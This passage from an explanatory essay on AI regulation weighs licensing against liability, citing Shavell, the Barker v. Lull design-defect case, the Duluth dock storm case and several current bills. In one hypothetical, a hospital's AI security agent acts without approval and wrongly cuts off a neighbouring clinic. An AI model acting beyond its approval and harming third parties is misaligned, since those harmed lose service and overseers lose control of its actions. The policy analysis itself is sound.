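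Political favouritism may be the greater danger. The Center for American Progress warns that under the White House's secret procedure, a president could hold back one company's model and clear a rival's. Requiring proof of need would leave more room for favouritism than requiring proof of safety, because the importance of a purpose is easier to dispute than a test result. The think tank wants compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

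### Licensing or liability

Instead of requiring a licence, a legislature could make deployers pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does. Liability also costs little to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

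A firm worth $1 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the expected harm and the firm's expected loss, but probably not close it for damage that large.

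Several current proposals use both approaches. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard. The July FRONTIER text, by contrast, would make verifiers immune from suits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

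#### Need as a defence

Proof of need could also come up in court. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing them, the jury may consider whether a safer design was feasible. This burden is close to having to prove necessity, but it arises only after someone has been hurt.

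Proving need does not settle whether a deployer should pay for the harm it causes. In 1905, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The state's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay the $500 in damage, because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense.

The same rule would suit AI. A hospital's AI security agent might wrongly cut off a neighbouring clinic while acting to stop an attack. If the hospital can prove that the agent had to act without approval, it should not be punished or ordered to switch the agent off, but it should still compensate the clinic. Courts could accept as proof only a comparison of alternatives that the deployer recorded before launch, so that lawyers could not invent a justification afterwards.

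A deployer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to look for a less risky alternative, so an official gains little by asking about need beforehand. This mostly applies to the retailer using the refund agent, because it can repay any customer who is shortchanged. A developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic can't expect to pay for all the harm, so it must prove that the release is necessary before going ahead.
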